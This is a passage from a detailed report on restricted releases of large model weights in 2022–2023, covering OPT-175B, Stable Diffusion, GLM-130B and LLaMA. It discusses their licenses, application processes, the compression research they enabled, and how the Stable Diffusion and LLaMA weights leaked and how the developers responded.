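None of the five studies addresses protein design. Such a project would probably have required fine-tuning, since OPT was trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuning was the hardest thing to do with a model this large.

### What researchers could have learned without the gated weights

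BLOOM can be used to test how much access to OPT-175B mattered, because the two models are nearly the same size and BLOOM's developers did not screen anyone. They relied instead on a license that let people use the model for free but prohibited 13 kinds of use. The smaller OPT models were also available without screening.

Le Scao and colleagues compared OPT-175B with BLOOM on seven English language tasks. OPT-175B generally did better when the prompt contained no worked example. With one example, BLOOM did better on four tasks and equally well on the other three. BLOOM also wrote better summaries in a test covering nine languages. It was therefore a reasonable substitute for OPT-175B for most research purposes.

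The GPTQ results show how far the substitution works. All the scores below are perplexities on the same Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Access | 16 bits | 4 bits, plain rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | Anyone | 9.56 | 10.98 | 9.63 | 10.27 |
| OPT-66B | Anyone | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 | 14.16 |
| OPT-175B | Approved applicants | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 8.68 |
| BLOOM-176B | Anyone | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 | 8.64 |

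Tests on BLOOM alone would have shown that GPTQ can compress a model of this size to 3 bits with little loss. They would have made GPTQ look less necessary at 4 bits, where plain rounding hardly hurt BLOOM but badly damaged OPT-175B. However, plain rounding did the same damage to the smaller OPT-30B, which researchers could use without applying for access.

OPT-175B helped explain an odd result. Larger models generally lost less from compression, but OPT-66B lost a great deal at 3 bits. Frantar and colleagues traced this to a large number of dead units, parts of the network that do nothing, in its early layers. Without OPT-175B, OPT-66B would have been the largest model in the series, and readers might have concluded that models that large do not compress well to 3 bits. BLOOM would have been the only evidence against this, and the next largest BLOOM model had just 7.1 billion parameters.

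The other compression studies depended on the gated weights even less. Dettmers and colleagues analysed outliers only in models of up to 13 billion parameters. SparseGPT also removed half of BLOOM's weights with little loss, and it worked about as well on OPT-66B, where perplexity went from 9.34 to 9.32. Sheng and colleagues measured FlexGen's speed with dummy weights, because speed depends on the number of weights, not their values. They used the real weights to check that 4-bit storage preserved accuracy. Accuracy at predicting words fell from 75.8% to 75.6% on OPT-175B and from 72.5% to 72.4% on OPT-30B, so the smaller model would have supported the same conclusion.

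The findings that did require OPT-175B are mostly about the model itself, namely its HELM scores and how it compares with BLOOM. These are useful, especially as a check on Meta's own tests. But Liang and colleagues needed only black-box access for HELM, and they tested GPT-3 the same way through OpenAI's API for $8,440. Meta could have enabled their study without letting anyone download the weights.

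Researchers who had the weights seem to have thought little about the access restrictions. Frantar and colleagues called OPT-175B "openly-available", and Liang and colleagues put it in the same category as BLOOM. This suggests that the terms did not hinder them, but they worked at places such as Stanford, ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, where applicants could easily meet Meta's criteria. Published papers can't show what applicants whom Meta had rejected or not yet answered would have done with the model.

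### What the hardware still ruled out

These methods all made OPT-175B cheaper to run, but training it further remained expensive. Full fine-tuning would take about 1.4 terabytes of memory by the earlier estimate, which means 18 data-centre GPUs costing about $450,000. None of the five studies fine-tuned the model. An approved group without a large cluster was therefore legally allowed to alter OPT-175B, but in practice could do little more than prompt it, compress it or examine parts of it.

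Most groups also could not run large evaluations. If each of HELM's 851,000 queries had taken as long as one of FlexGen's test prompts, a single 16 GB card would have needed about nine months. This estimate is rough because HELM's prompts were longer on average, but many required a one-token answer. Sheng and colleagues used FlexGen to run seven small parts of HELM on a 30-billion-parameter model, which took 21 hours.

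Liang and colleagues used a copy of OPT-175B hosted on the Together Research Computer, which links computing clusters at several institutions, so they did not need to own the processors. They also published every prompt and answer, so anyone could read OPT-175B's replies to hundreds of thousands of test questions without applying to Meta or owning a GPU.

Another option was Petals, which splits a model among GPUs in different places. When Sheng and colleagues tested it on a fast network, 24 GPUs running OPT-175B produced about two tokens per second in total. Petals suited people who wanted quick replies, while FlexGen generated more tokens per second on each GPU.

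### What became of the methods

The compression methods have outlasted interest in OPT-175B. Dettmers and colleagues built LLM.int8() into Hugging Face's widely used software library, so people could easily apply it to other models. GPTQ is still a standard baseline. *G²PTQ* (2026), which presents a newer quantization method, reports results against it. Later work on pruning, such as *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining* (2024), also cites SparseGPT.

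HELM has kept growing, and by December 2024 it covered models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to the list in *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024). *VHELM* (2024), a version of HELM, applies the same approach to 22 models that take images as well as text.

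## Stable Diffusion and GLM-130B: two restricted releases of August 2022

In August 2022, three months after Meta began taking applications for OPT-175B, two other groups restricted downloads of their models. Stability AI, a London startup, and its partners let researchers request the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Tsinghua University in Beijing offered GLM-130B, a language model somewhat smaller than OPT-175B, for noncommercial research. GLM-130B needed a server full of GPUs, but Stable Diffusion ran on a single gaming card, so its release tested how well restricting access works when almost anyone can run the model.

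### Stable Diffusion's researcher stage

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI supplied the computers. On 10 August, Stability AI announced that about 1,000 researchers would get the model, according to the French trade site ActuIA. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI said that Hugging Face would host the weights for people who obtained access, and promised a public release "soon". Rombach's research group, CompVis, created the page for version 1.3, *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* (2022), the same day.

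80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that the team let only academic researchers request the weights, to prevent misuse and harm. The team was already planning a more permissive license for the public. Neither announcement explains how anyone checked the requests.

The restriction covered only the weights. Anyone could download the code, and more than 10,000 beta testers were generating 1.7 million images a day through a server on the chat platform Discord.

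The weights were also small by the standards of language models. The two main parts of Stable Diffusion have 860 million and 123 million parameters, which take up about 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. At one gigabit per second, a 2 GB file downloads in 16 seconds, while OPT-175B takes 47 minutes. The researchers' version needed less than 10 GB of GPU memory.

### The leak on 4chan

The researcher-only restriction seems to have held for about a week. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which is dated 17 August, seven days after the researcher stage opened, someone reportedly leaked the model on the anonymous message board 4chan before the public release. Users there made pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities.

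There is little evidence for the details of the leak. The database cites one news report, TechCrunch's *Deepfakes: Uncensored AI art model prompts ethics questions*, which describes the model's uptake in its first week and so probably appeared after the public release. ActuIA also reported the leak and the pornographic images but named no source, so it may have been repeating TechCrunch. Neither the database nor ActuIA identifies who leaked the files or which version they were. They were most likely version 1.3, since approved researchers had it. The weights may have been circulating for a day or two before 17 August.

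OpenAI kept its image model, DALL-E 2, on its own computers, where a filter blocked requests for pictures of public figures. People running Stable Diffusion at home had no such filter, which helps explain the misuse.

### How Stable Diffusion's developers responded

Stability AI went ahead with the public release on 22 August, five days after the date of the reported leak. The announcement, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, does not mention a leak. It describes two safeguards that the company had added with help from Hugging Face and others:

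- a license, called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, that allows commercial use but makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and that must accompany every copy;
- a classifier that checks finished images and removes unwanted ones.

The classifier was on by default, but users could adjust it or, as ActuIA noted, turn it off. It was part of the surrounding software, so anyone with just the weights could run them without it. Stability AI had more control over DreamStudio, its website for generating images. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the site restricted sexual and violent prompts but that the downloadable model would not.

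The public got version 1.4, which was hardly different from the researchers' version. According to CompVis's published training history, version 1.4 was trained for 30,000 more steps than 1.3, out of about 1.17 million, and the last stage used a slightly different selection of images. Anyone who wanted to make celebrity deepfakes on 17 August could therefore have made them on 22 August with a model at least as good. The leak gave such people a few extra days, but most of the later misuse would have been possible without it.

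Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, had defended open access before the leak. In comments quoted by The Decoder on 14 August, he conceded that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird" but called it condescending not to trust society with the technology. He also argued that free availability would let the community develop countermeasures. That may be true over several years, but it was little help to the people in the first deepfakes. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2022) raised a concern about who had made the decision. Mostaque said that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. The piece gave him some credit for this but found little evidence of oversight and predicted that use of the model would go largely unpoliced.

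Hugging Face kept an access notice on the pages for version 1.3 after the public release. On 23 August one of its employees proposed stricter wording for two of these pages, in *Updating gated access wording to be more serious about license* (2022) and *Updating gated license details to be a bit more serious* (2022), and a colleague accepted both changes the next day. The employee gave no reason beyond the titles, so the changes may be unrelated to 4chan. By then the notice served only as a reminder of the license, because version 1.4 was freely available.

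Runway, one of Stability AI's partners, later published version 1.5 of the model, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, Hugging Face staff said they did not know what agreements the two companies had. They flagged the page while they waited for a formal legal request, and closed the thread when Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the complaint. When several organizations build a model together, each may hold a copy of the weights and believe it has the right to publish them, and the site hosting them has no easy way to tell who is correct.

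### GLM-130B's form and license

Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group announced its model on 4 August in *GLM-130B* (2022). Zhipu.AI, a Chinese startup, had lent the group 96 servers with eight GPUs each. By 3 July the model had trained on more than 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. This was over twice as much text as Meta used for OPT-175B. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GLM-130B scored 80.2% and GPT-3 76.2%.

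The group started the project partly because most people could not use GPT-3. It wanted a model that "anyone, anywhere can download". Tsinghua KEG described the weights as publicly available on GitHub, and the paper *GLM-130B* calls the project an attempt to open-source a model of this size.

In practice, people had to fill in a form to request GLM-130B's weights. A copy of the project's instructions in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms (2024), last updated in March 2025, has two download links that both lead to the same Google form. The instructions, the launch post and the license set no eligibility criteria and do not mention a review of the answers. Staff may have read each response, or the form may have sent out a download address automatically and served only to record who had asked. Meta, by contrast, published its eligibility rules for OPT-175B and said its staff checked requests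 by hand. GLM-130B may therefore have been either a gated release or an open-weight release with a registration form.

The GLM-130B Model Team's *The GLM-130B License* permits only noncommercial research, and the team can revoke it. Users may not transfer or sublicense it, and they may not use the model for commercial, military or illegal purposes. In one respect it is better drafted than Meta's license for OPT-175B, which does not mention weights. Tsinghua's license defines the licensed software as the "model parameters", so it clearly covers the weights and not only the code.

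The license also forbids any act that "may undermine China's national security and national unity" or harm the public interest, and it sends disputes to a district court in Beijing. These terms could discourage some of the research that outsiders would most want to do. For example, a political scientist comparing what the model writes about Taiwan in Chinese and in English could not be sure of complying with them.

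Tsinghua did not mention a leak in its instructions or its 2023 talks about the model. A leaked copy might have attracted little notice, since anyone could fill out the form and few people could run the model.

### Hardware and demand

Tsinghua chose 130 billion parameters so the model would fit on one server. Its weights take up 260 GB, and a server with eight 40 GB GPUs has 320 GB of GPU memory. On 24 August, 20 days after the launch, the group published a version with 4-bit weights. According to zai-org's *GLM-130B*, the project's GitHub page, this version ran on four 24 GB gaming cards with almost no loss of quality.

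GLM-130B was unusually easy to compress, probably because its weights had fewer of the extreme values that make rounding inaccurate. In the talk *ChatGLM*, Dong (2023), a member of the Tsinghua group, showed that the weights in two parts of GLM-130B's network were more tightly clustered than BLOOM's. Dong attributed this to the training method, in which the model fills in blanks in a text.

Dong also reported that more than 1,000 research institutions in 60 countries asked to download GLM-130B between August 2022 and March 2023. Tang, the project's leader, put the number of countries at 69 in another talk, *ChatGLM*. The institutions included Stanford, MIT and Cambridge, as well as companies such as Google, Huawei, Tencent and China Construction Bank. Neither speaker reported how many people received the weights.

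Stable Diffusion attracted a much wider public. Its beta test alone had ten times as many participants as GLM-130B had institutions, although a single institution may have many users. A week after the release, Willison (2022) stressed in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that people with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model on their own computers.

| | Stable Diffusion | GLM-130B |
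|---|---|---|
| Output | Images | Chinese and English text |
| Parameters | About 1 billion | 130 billion |
| Hardware at first | One graphics card with 10 GB | Eight 40 GB data-centre GPUs |
| Hardware by the end of August 2022 | One graphics card with 6.9 GB | Four 24 GB gaming cards |
| Recorded demand | Over 10,000 beta testers before release | Requests from over 1,000 institutions in about eight months |
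| How people got the weights | Request for academic research, then open download | Google form |
| Planned length of the restriction | Until a public release "soon"; it lasted 12 days | No end date; the form was still in use in 2025 |
| Reported leak | On 4chan, around 17 August | None mentioned by Tsinghua |

Tsinghua's later releases suggest that size and ease of access explain much of this difference. In March 2023 it released ChatGLM-6B, a chatbot with about 6 billion parameters that needed only 6 GB of GPU memory and could be downloaded without the form. Dong reported 3 million downloads by 23 June. That number includes repeat downloads, and a chatbot is more appealing than a model without chat training, so the comparison with GLM-130B is rough. According to a later talk by Tsinghua KEG (2023), Tsinghua withheld the weights of the large version, ChatGLM-130B, and offered it through an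 API.

### What Meta could have learned by February 2023

Both August 2022 releases were public well before Meta opened applications for LLaMA, though Meta may not have considered them. Stable Diffusion was the better guide to what would happen to LLaMA's smaller versions. Unlike OPT-175B, LLaMA-7B could run on a single gaming card, and it needed 17 GB of memory, not far above Stable Diffusion's 10 GB.

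In August 2022, it was reasonable to object that an image generator appeals to people who would never bother with a language model, particularly one without chat training. That objection was much weaker by February 2023, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and many people had found they liked talking to language models.

GLM-130B showed how quickly the hardware requirements for running a large model could drop. With 4-bit weights, LLaMA-7B would need less memory than the public version of Stable Diffusion. Meta could have expected somebody to try this within weeks, and could have assessed the risk of a leak by assuming that an ordinary laptop could run the model.

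Stability AI's plan also still worked after the leak, because the company had always intended to publish the weights. They became public only a few days early, and the company soon had a public license and a default filter in place. A leak does far more damage to the plans of a developer that wants to restrict a model indefinitely. Before sending out the first download link, Meta could have decided what it would do if the weights became public, including which terms it would offer to people without approved access and whether it would try to have copies removed.

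Meta had at least some contact with Tsinghua's process, since both Dong and Tang list it among the organizations that asked for GLM-130B. But Dong's count runs to March 2023, so the request may have come after LLaMA's release.

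## LLaMA: the application process and the decision behind it

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, almost ten months after OPT-175B. The name, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, covers four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code for running them under the open-source GPL v3 license, so anyone could download and change it. To get the weights, people had to apply and accept a noncommercial research license.

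In 2022 Meta let anyone download every OPT model except the largest, but it required an application even for LLaMA-7B. The announcement does not explain the change. One plausible reason is that a model's size had become a poor guide to its ability. Guillaume Lample, who helped build LLaMA, wrote in a launch-day post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed both GPT-3 and OPT-175B on most benchmarks. If Meta had again released its smaller models openly, it would have given everyone a better model than the one it had restricted the year before.

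### Small models trained on more text

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on more text does better than a larger one trained on less. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) also considered the cost of running the model. They pointed out that a developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. It can therefore make sense to train a small model for much longer, even if training a larger one to the same quality would be cheaper.

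DeepMind's findings suggested about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and it was still improving when training ended. OPT-175B's training data came to about one token per parameter.

| Model | Training tokens | Training time in GPU hours | Weights at 16 bits | GPUs in Meta's standard setup |
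|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 82,432 | 14 GB | 1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 135,168 | 26 GB | 2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | 66 GB | 4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | 130 GB | 8 |

By the same paper's estimate, OPT-175B took 809,472 GPU hours, six times as many as LLaMA-13B. The weights of all four LLaMA models total 236 GB, less than OPT-175B's 350 GB.

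Touvron and colleagues expected LLaMA-13B to widen access to language models because it could run on a single V100, one of Nvidia's older data-centre GPUs. With a fifth added for working memory, the model needs about 31 GB, so it only just fits on the larger version of the V100, which has 32 GB. Meta's code split the model across two GPUs, so anyone with a single card had to merge the two parts first. Even LLaMA-7B ran out of memory on some 24 GB gaming cards when people first tried it, though some users fixed this by lowering the number of prompts Meta's example program handled at once. These problems were small compared with finding six data-centre GPUs to run OPT-175B.

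### How LLaMA-13B compared with GPT-3

The table shows ten of the tests on which Touvron and colleagues reported scores for both families. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the right ending | 78.9 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
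| WinoGrande, working out what a word refers to | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| ARC, easier science questions | 68.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC, harder science questions | 51.4 | 47.6 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 57.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| RACE, middle-school reading exams | 58.4 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| RACE, high-school reading exams | 45.5 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9 | 35.1 | 46.9 |

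LLaMA-13B scored higher than GPT-3 on eight of the ten benchmarks and about a point lower on the other two. LLaMA-7B scored higher than GPT-3 on only four, and it did much worse on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge.

GPT-3 dated from 2020, however, and for the first seven tests Touvron and colleagues copied its scores from earlier publications instead of running the model themselves. OpenAI had since trained better models. One of these, code-davinci-002, scored 77.4 on MMLU, far above LLaMA-13B and well above LLaMA-65B's 63.4. Brief fine-tuning on instructions raised LLaMA-65B's score to 68.9.

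Anyone willing to pay could already get text of GPT-3's quality through OpenAI's API. With LLaMA-13B, a person could generate it on their own machine, where no company could monitor their requests or cut off their access. LLaMA's small size made it useful to a university group with one GPU, but would also make an unauthorized copy just as useful to everyone else.

### Applying for the weights

According to *LLaMA*, Meta's GitHub page for the project, applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a signed link to those it approved. Approved applicants pasted the link into a script that downloaded the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

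The first approvals seem to have taken several days. On 1 March people were still asking on the GitHub page whether anyone had been given access, and by 2 March others were reporting download and memory problems. The weights reached public file-sharing networks almost immediately afterwards, so access may have been limited to approved applicants for only a day or two after the links went out.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) reuses the list of eligible applicants from OPT, which includes people from civil society organizations. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, a summary of the models and their limitations, has a narrower focus, listing the primary intended users as researchers in language processing, machine learning and AI, and the primary use as research on language models themselves. A charity that wanted to try LLaMA on its own documents could therefore apply, but it was not among the primary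 intended users.

As with OPT, independent researchers had no obvious way to get access. The day after the launch, one person complained on the GitHub page that the rules would have excluded Einstein, who was working in a patent office, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who dropped out of university. People without an institution had reason to complain, though the examples are a little unfair, since Zuckerberg could presumably have applied through an industrial laboratory.

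### What Meta disclosed about its checks

Meta gave fewer details about how it vetted LLaMA applicants than it had for OPT. In its announcement, it said only that it would grant access "on a case-by-case basis".

| | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Models that required an application | The largest only | All four |
| Published priorities | Earlier publications, a matching institutional email address and a detailed research plan | None in the announcement |
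| Published account of the review | Staff checked each form by hand for accuracy and consistency | Case-by-case decisions |
| Code anyone could download | Code for training and running the model | Code for running the models |
| Requests Meta reported | Over 4,500 in 12 weeks | Over 100,000 in 21 weeks |

Meta may have used the same checks for LLaMA as for OPT-175B, since the eligible groups were identical, or it may have loosened them to cope with demand. The announcement does not cover who read the forms, what counted against an applicant or whether Meta asked how people would store the files.

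More than three months after the launch, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Zuckerberg a letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), asking how many researchers Meta had approved and what criteria it had used to select and vet them. They also asked what technical and administrative safeguards Meta had put in place to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's own systems.

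Meta (2023) reported the 100,000 requests in its announcement of Llama 2, the next version, on 18 July 2023. In the announcement, Meta said the requests came from researchers but did not say how many it had approved. They average about 700 a day, compared with about 54 a day for OPT. If Meta had kept approving eight applicants a day, as it did for OPT, it would have approved only about 1,150 by that date. It must either have worked much faster or left most people waiting.

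The total is also a poor measure of how many researchers wanted the weights in February. Most of the 21 weeks came after the leak, which brought LLaMA a lot of publicity, and the count may include people who applied more than once. Some people presumably applied because they wanted a copy they were allowed to use, even though they could find one elsewhere. People were still applying for the original models long after Meta had released better ones. In January 2025, a researcher wrote on the GitHub page that they had heard nothing for two weeks and were trying again.

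### The license

Meta reused much of the OPT license for LLaMA, including the ban on commercial use. People accepted the license by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. They promised not to break its restrictions or "permit, assist or cause any third party" to do so. An approved researcher who gave the files to a company for use in a product would have broken the license along with the company.

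Like the OPT license, the LLaMA license never mentions weights or parameters. A court might well decide that the weights count as software, but Meta could have removed the doubt by naming them, as Tsinghua had.

The licensing was also somewhat confusing at launch. The code was under GPL v3, which permits commercial use, while the weights were under what the model card called a "non-commercial bespoke license". But on the first day, a user on the GitHub page quoted a statement that Meta was releasing all the models to the research community under GPL v3. Someone who read only that statement could reasonably have thought they were free to build a product on LLaMA.

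Meta's public descriptions did not clarify this. Meta began its announcement by saying it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and Lample called the weights "open and available" in his post. Zuckerberg was more precise, promising to make the model available to the AI research community in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023).

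### Why Meta restricted LLaMA

Meta's official reason for restricting access was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". When someone on X asked why people had to apply, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) connects this reply to Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that Meta had released openly in November 2022. Its public demo generated citations to papers that did not exist and text about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut the demo down after three days of criticism.

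Galactica may explain why Meta became stricter and put even the small LLaMA models behind an application form. It can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had restricted access to OPT-175B six months before Galactica.

How strict the approval process needed to be depends on which of the two reasons carried more weight. A process meant to prevent misuse fails if even one approved person passes on the files. A light check may be enough to avoid another public scandal, because the developer mainly needs to be able to say that it gave the model only to researchers who understood its faults. Meta's process looks better suited to the second aim, since it checked people only before the download. After the leak, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the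 company still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

Touvron and colleagues hoped that sharing the weights would let outside researchers help make language models more robust and less biased, and would save others from repeating the training. They estimated that developing LLaMA had emitted about 1,015 tons of carbon dioxide. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, argued in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that Facebook also had a commercial motive, using open access to set itself apart from its competitors. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells access to closed models, but Clark's explanation fits what Meta did next.

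Meta published little about how it had weighed the risks, though the paper does include tests of the models' output. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures preference for stereotypes, LLaMA-65B scored 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3 and OPT-175B, although it did much worse than OPT-175B on religion. LLaMA-65B's text was somewhat more toxic than that of the smaller LLaMA models, and asking it to be polite and respectful raised its toxicity score from 0.128 to 0.141. Touvron and colleagues warned that such tests were not enough to understand the risks fully.

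None of these tests addresses what might happen if the weights spread beyond the approved researchers. Blumenthal and Hawley concluded in the U.S. Senate letter that Meta appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment before the release, or even to have considered its ethical implications. The second charge is slightly overstated, because the model card's ethics section warns of misinformation and offensive output. But that section is written for people who might build applications on LLaMA and does not discuss a leak. Meta may have assessed the risk privately. The senators requested any such assessment and asked whom Meta had consulted inside and outside the company.

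More is public about the argument inside Meta over the next model, Llama 2. LeCun told Goldman that after the leak, so many people asked Meta to open up its models that its leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to do so. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research team, wanted an open release because they expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Other executives worried about the legal consequences if someone used the model for hacking. It was also unclear how Meta would charge for something it had given away.

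The same people may not have made the same arguments before February, when nobody had yet seen how popular LLaMA would be. But LeCun had favored openness for much longer. When Zuckerberg recruited him to run Facebook's new AI laboratory in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether the company would open-source its work. The restrictions on LLaMA therefore went against the long-held views of Meta's most senior AI scientist, which makes it more likely that they were a concession to Galactica's critics.

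## How the LLaMA weights leaked and what Meta did

About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of its weights. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a larger set of files from one another. No website has to store the weights, and people can keep downloading them as long as someone shares a complete copy.

### The post on 4chan

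Accounts of when the weights leaked differ by a day. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop both date the post to Friday 3 March 2023. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday 2 March, at about 9:45 pm Indian time. It places the post in a thread about chatbots on 4chan's technology board and gives the poster's username as "llamanon". Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was Thursday morning in the United States at that time. The Indian report is more detailed, so 2 March seems more likely. The American reporters may have dated the leak from when it spread beyond 4chan.

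Someone soon posted the torrent link on Meta's own GitHub project page in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files that others can read while the owners consider it. The user proposed adding the link to save Meta bandwidth, and included the Google form people had been filling in to apply for access. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the application process. A second pull request offered a torrent with a different set of weights.

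The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with Meta's official version and that they matched.

### The signed link inside the torrent

Whoever made the torrent had left a working signed link in it, apparently by accident. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, got impatient with the download, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found the link, which Meta had sent to the leaker, in one of them. Presser gave this account in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the transcript on GitHub as shawwn (2023).

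The file with the link was a short download program that had come with the torrent. Presser put it in a GitHub repository called llama-dl and announced it on Twitter. Meta switched the link off within two hours. Presser recorded the change at 2:43 am US Central time, probably on the night of 4 to 5 March, in the repository's instructions (shawwn's *llama-dl*). By 3:58 am Presser had copied all the weights to Cloudflare's storage service, R2, and changed the program to fetch them from there.

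Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte downloaded, so giving away large files is expensive. At an illustrative price of ten cents per gigabyte, 1,000 complete downloads of LLaMA would cost about $23,500. Cloudflare did not charge for downloads from its R2 storage service.

Presser measured how long each method took to deliver all four models:

| Source | Approximate speed | Time for all four models |
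|---|---|---|
| Torrent, on 4 March | 11 MB per second | 6 hours |
| Meta's servers, through the leaked link | 200 MB per second | 19 minutes |
| Presser's copy on Cloudflare | 40 MB per second | 98 minutes |

Reports disagree about what the first torrent contained. Analytics India Magazine reported only the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter models, which take up 144 GB. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, described the leak as the entire 235 GB package. At 11 MB per second, the smaller set would have taken under four hours to download and the full set about six, which matches Presser's estimate. A torrent with all four models was therefore probably circulating by 4 March, even if the first post offered only two.

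Presser defended the copy by saying that the torrent was already out and determined people could get the weights anyway. This is true, but the copy also let less determined people start the download with a single command. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models as a result. Presser accepted that letting anyone experiment with such models might become dangerous within the following ten years, but thought LLaMA was not yet that dangerous.

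### Whether Meta found the leaker

Meta could probably have found out whose link it was. Presser assumed that the company generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could check the one in the torrent against its list. He also doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, because the company sent that kind of link to outsiders. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier, but said Meta seemed to have taken no action in the following days.

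Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. It does not appear to have publicly named the leaker or announced any penalty, though it may have dealt with the person privately. A match would also have identified only the application, because the applicant might have given a false name or a colleague with access to the same computer might have copied the files.

### Meta's public statement

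Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak when Vice asked about it. Its spokesperson said the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier language models, and stood by the release strategy. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Meta would continue to give the weights to approved researchers. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023), Meta also said it would not stop its open research.

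The statement attributed the problem to people who had "tried to circumvent the approval process". That doesn't seem to fit what happened, because the link in the torrent was one that Meta itself had sent out. The leaker got the weights by passing Meta's check, either as a real researcher who then broke the license or by lying on the form. Two senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks in their letter to Zuckerberg that June, according to the U.S. Senate copy.

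Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". The model was still relatively closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. This criticism was fair, because an independent researcher who wanted to respect the license still had no obvious way to get the model, while a spammer could download the torrent. By continuing to approve applicants, Meta at least gave researchers a copy they were allowed to use, and doing so added little risk once the weights were public.

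People disagreed about how much harm the leak would cause. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a flood of personalized spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to such warnings that nobody seemed to have documented a case of the malicious use predicted for language models. Their argument was based on models that were already available, and LLaMA had been public for only a few days, so it could not show what would happen with LLaMA.

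Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, was more worried about trust between companies and academics. She told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology, companies would find it harder to release anything.

### The takedown notices

Meta also began sending takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law. These notices demand that a website remove material said to infringe copyright. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes the law's safe harbor, which gives websites a reason to comply by shielding them from liability for what their users upload if they act on valid notices.

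Meta's first known takedown request came within days of the leak. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights and shared a staff message telling a user that Meta had asked for the removal of a "published model". Vice described the message as coming from GitHub, but it more likely came from Hugging Face, since it concerned a published model.

The notice that attracted the most attention went to GitHub on 20 March, about two weeks after Presser put the weights on Cloudflare. The company OpSec Online wrote it for Meta. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) identifies LLaMA as the copyrighted work and lists one infringing address, Presser's llama-dl.

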